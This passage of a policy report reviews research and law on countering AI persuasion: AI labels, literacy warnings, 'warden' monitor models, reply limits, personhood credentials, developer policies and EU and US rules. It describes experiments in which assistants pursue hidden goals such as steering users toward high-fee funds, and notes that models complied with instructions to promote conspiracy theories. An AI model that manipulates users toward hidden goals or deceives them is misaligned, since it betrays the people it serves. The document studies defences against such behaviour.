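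Two other experiments deceived people about who was arguing with them. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of conspiracy theories or other poorly supported beliefs. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two groups. Afterwards, only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

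*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered belief by 7.9 points when people knew it was an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

The gap may be smaller than this, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in that group. If the 87 had been included and shown no effect, the group's average would have been about 9.3 points, only slightly above the result for an openly labelled AI. Still, the study suggests that some propagandists have a reason to hide their bots, at least on health topics.

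An AI label can be useful even if it doesn't change how persuasive a message is. It lets people decide whether to confide in a machine, or spend an evening arguing with one that cannot change its instructions. It also lets a councillor reading a forum exclude automated accounts when judging what residents think. Labels should be assessed partly on whether they make these choices possible, which the experiments on attitude change didn't measure.

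### Warnings about what the AI wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to promote a specific policy using facts and evidence and to hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. These participants also argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative.

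The order to hide its goal may have caused much of this reaction. A campaign that had to disclose its aims would have little reason to give such an order, so an honest disclosure might have less effect. People might also get used to seeing disclosures. But some voters would probably leave after reading the card, whereas participants had to stay for at least two turns.

A more general warning also reduced persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, some participants read a few sentences explaining that someone can prompt a chatbot to persuade and that it may present one side selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side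 the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

The estimate that a warning cuts persuasion by half is less certain than this margin suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reduction in points instead of percentages, it was only about 2 points, which would be about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift in views without a warning. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, but both show a real reduction.

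General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The warning might make them just as resistant to an AI that gives accurate information.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that a warning can also make a truthful AI less persuasive. GPT-4.1 tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message made the correction 28% less effective. A politician could use the same tactic to discourage supporters from listening to an AI that contradicts the politician's claims.

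Disclosure also did little in a shopping experiment. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a chatbot promoted randomly chosen "sponsored" books while helping people pick one to keep. The share who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without disclosure and 55.5% with a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps people didn't mind being steered toward a book they might enjoy anyway. They may resist more when a chatbot argues against a political opinion they already hold.

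### A second AI that watches the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model, called a warden, that reads the conversation as it happens. After each message from the first AI, the warden either sends the user a private note or does nothing. It can therefore flag a specific message as suspicious, which isn't possible with a warning given beforehand. The warden can't block or rewrite messages.

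In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which investment to choose, which strategy to present to a board, and which files to let a coding assistant open. In two of the decisions, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with high broker fees, and in the other two it gave honest help. Half the participants had a warden.

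The assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks but only 19 in hiring, where it was not statistically significant. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the assistant it watched, Gemini 3 Flash, so a user might not need the most advanced model for protection.

The warden also caused unnecessary suspicion. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden followed it to the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated correct advice about expected returns as an attempt to steer the user.

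Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often assistants have hidden goals. If the assistant had a hidden goal in 50 of 1,000 conversations, a warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions and cause about 82, at the experiment's rates. Assuming both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the warden would prevent as much harm as it caused only if about one conversation in five involved a hidden goal. That assumption somewhat overstates the harm the warden does, because some people who refused an honest request for file access offered a safer alternative.

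Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. Wardens reduced the hidden-goal success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but the honest assistants' success rate fell by 14.8 points. Notes that explained the problem worked much better than a fixed risk warning. Simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did, so these results are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how much wardens would help real people.

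*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 150 people who were planning a trip and preparing a work presentation. An animated dog warned them when software detected tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. Immediate warnings reduced how often people followed the manipulative recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7% of the time. Requiring people to write a response to the warning, or teaching them about the tactics beforehand, had no significant effect. Each version had only about 30 participants, so it is too early to conclude that the less successful ones don't work.

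Neither experiment tested political persuasion, which would be harder for a monitor to judge. The warden was instructed to look for false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and similar warning signs. An AI that gives 37 accurate facts supporting one side may show none of these. To flag one-sidedness, the monitor would have to decide what a balanced account of the pension age looks like, and its own political bias would affect that decision. The monitor would also read every private conversation, although running it on the user's device would reduce the privacy risk.

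### Slower and shorter replies

In the expert study, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers made it reply as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. Limiting the speed and length of AI's replies might therefore remove much of its advantage without anyone having to judge its arguments.

The slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters, and it could talk with thousands of people at once. Such a limit would make each conversation less effective but would hardly reduce the number of people the AI could reach.

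A limit on reply length would also be hard to enforce. It would stop a student from getting a long explanation of immigration policy, and a developer cannot always tell that request from a political argument. A campaign could split one long reply into six short ones, and anyone running an open model on their own computer could ignore the limit. Regulators could more plausibly apply it to registered campaigns' chatbots, whose operators and purpose are known, but that would leave out covert operations. Researchers also don't know whether length or speed matters more, so they can't yet say which one to limit.

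### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Labels and warnings depend on someone admitting that an account is automated. Personhood credentials would instead let real people prove that they are human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue for such tools as a way to tell who is real online while preserving privacy. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design them, describes three parties: the user, an issuer and the online service. A system could work like this:

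1. The issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It might use an official document, a meeting or a scan of the person's iris.
2. The person receives a digital credential and keeps it on their own device.
3. When they join a forum, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof. This mathematical method shows that the person holds a valid credential without revealing their name or which credential it is.
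4. The forum allows one account per credential, using a code that differs from site to site so that sites cannot link the person's accounts.

On the local forum described earlier, the opponent of the housing plan would then need 24 willing people to open 24 fake accounts. But the system limits only the number of accounts and doesn't control who writes the posts, so a verified person could still paste in AI-written text, and a propagandist could rent credentials from people who need money.

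Requiring credentials to post also weakens anonymity, even if the cryptography works perfectly. The issuer may know who has a credential, and a government that controls the issuer could refuse one to a dissident. People may reasonably fear that someone will later link their posts to their identity. Those who lack documents or don't want an iris scan could lose their place in public debate. A less drastic option is to let unverified accounts post but exclude them from votes and trending lists.

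Platforms can also ban undisclosed bots without checking everyone's identity. The Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment required people to disclose AI-written comments, yet the researchers' accounts posted there for months, and Reddit's filters missed some of them. A ban gives a platform grounds to remove the bots it finds, but finding them is harder, and stricter filters would remove more real people by mistake.

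### Developers' own rules

AI companies can test how persuasive or manipulative a model is before they release it, and can restrict how customers use it. They disagree about how central those tests should be. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for before release. The company said it would instead handle the risk through usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the abilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

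OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed its rules in September 2025 to allow more ordinary political writing, but kept its bans on deceptive election material and voter targeting. A ban on all campaigning is easier to state, but it also prevents a small charity from using AI for honest campaigning.

We can't tell from written rules how a model will behave. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories, only GPT-5.2 usually didn't comply. Even if one developer makes its model resist such misuse, its competitors may not do the same, and the developer can't control models that people download and run themselves.

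### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most extensive rules relevant to machine persuasion. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the Act's dates in July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbots must tell people that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
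| Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover the two transparency rules, which are in Article 50 of the Act. According to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, chatbot providers need not tell people that they are talking to an AI if this is obvious from the context. The duty to disclose the AI does not require providers to reveal whom the chatbot represents or what its goal is. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only disclosing this further information reduced persuasion.

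The marking rule requires a hidden signal that software can read, which could help platforms find AI-written posts. But a propagandist can avoid the mark by rewriting the text or using a model that doesn't add one. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

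The ban on manipulation is stronger but narrow. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts people's behaviour, and causes harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that wins votes with accurate, one-sided facts.

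The Act's high-risk rules address persuasion more directly. They cover systems meant to influence how people vote, if voters see the output directly, so a campaign chatbot would probably qualify. Its makers would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but have been postponed to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A separate EU law requires political advertisers to name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it doesn't govern chatbots.

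American states have taken narrower steps. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a purchase or a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies to public websites and apps, so it may not cover campaign text messages. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create and distribute a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. Neither law restricts an AI that discloses it is an AI and argues for a candidate in text.
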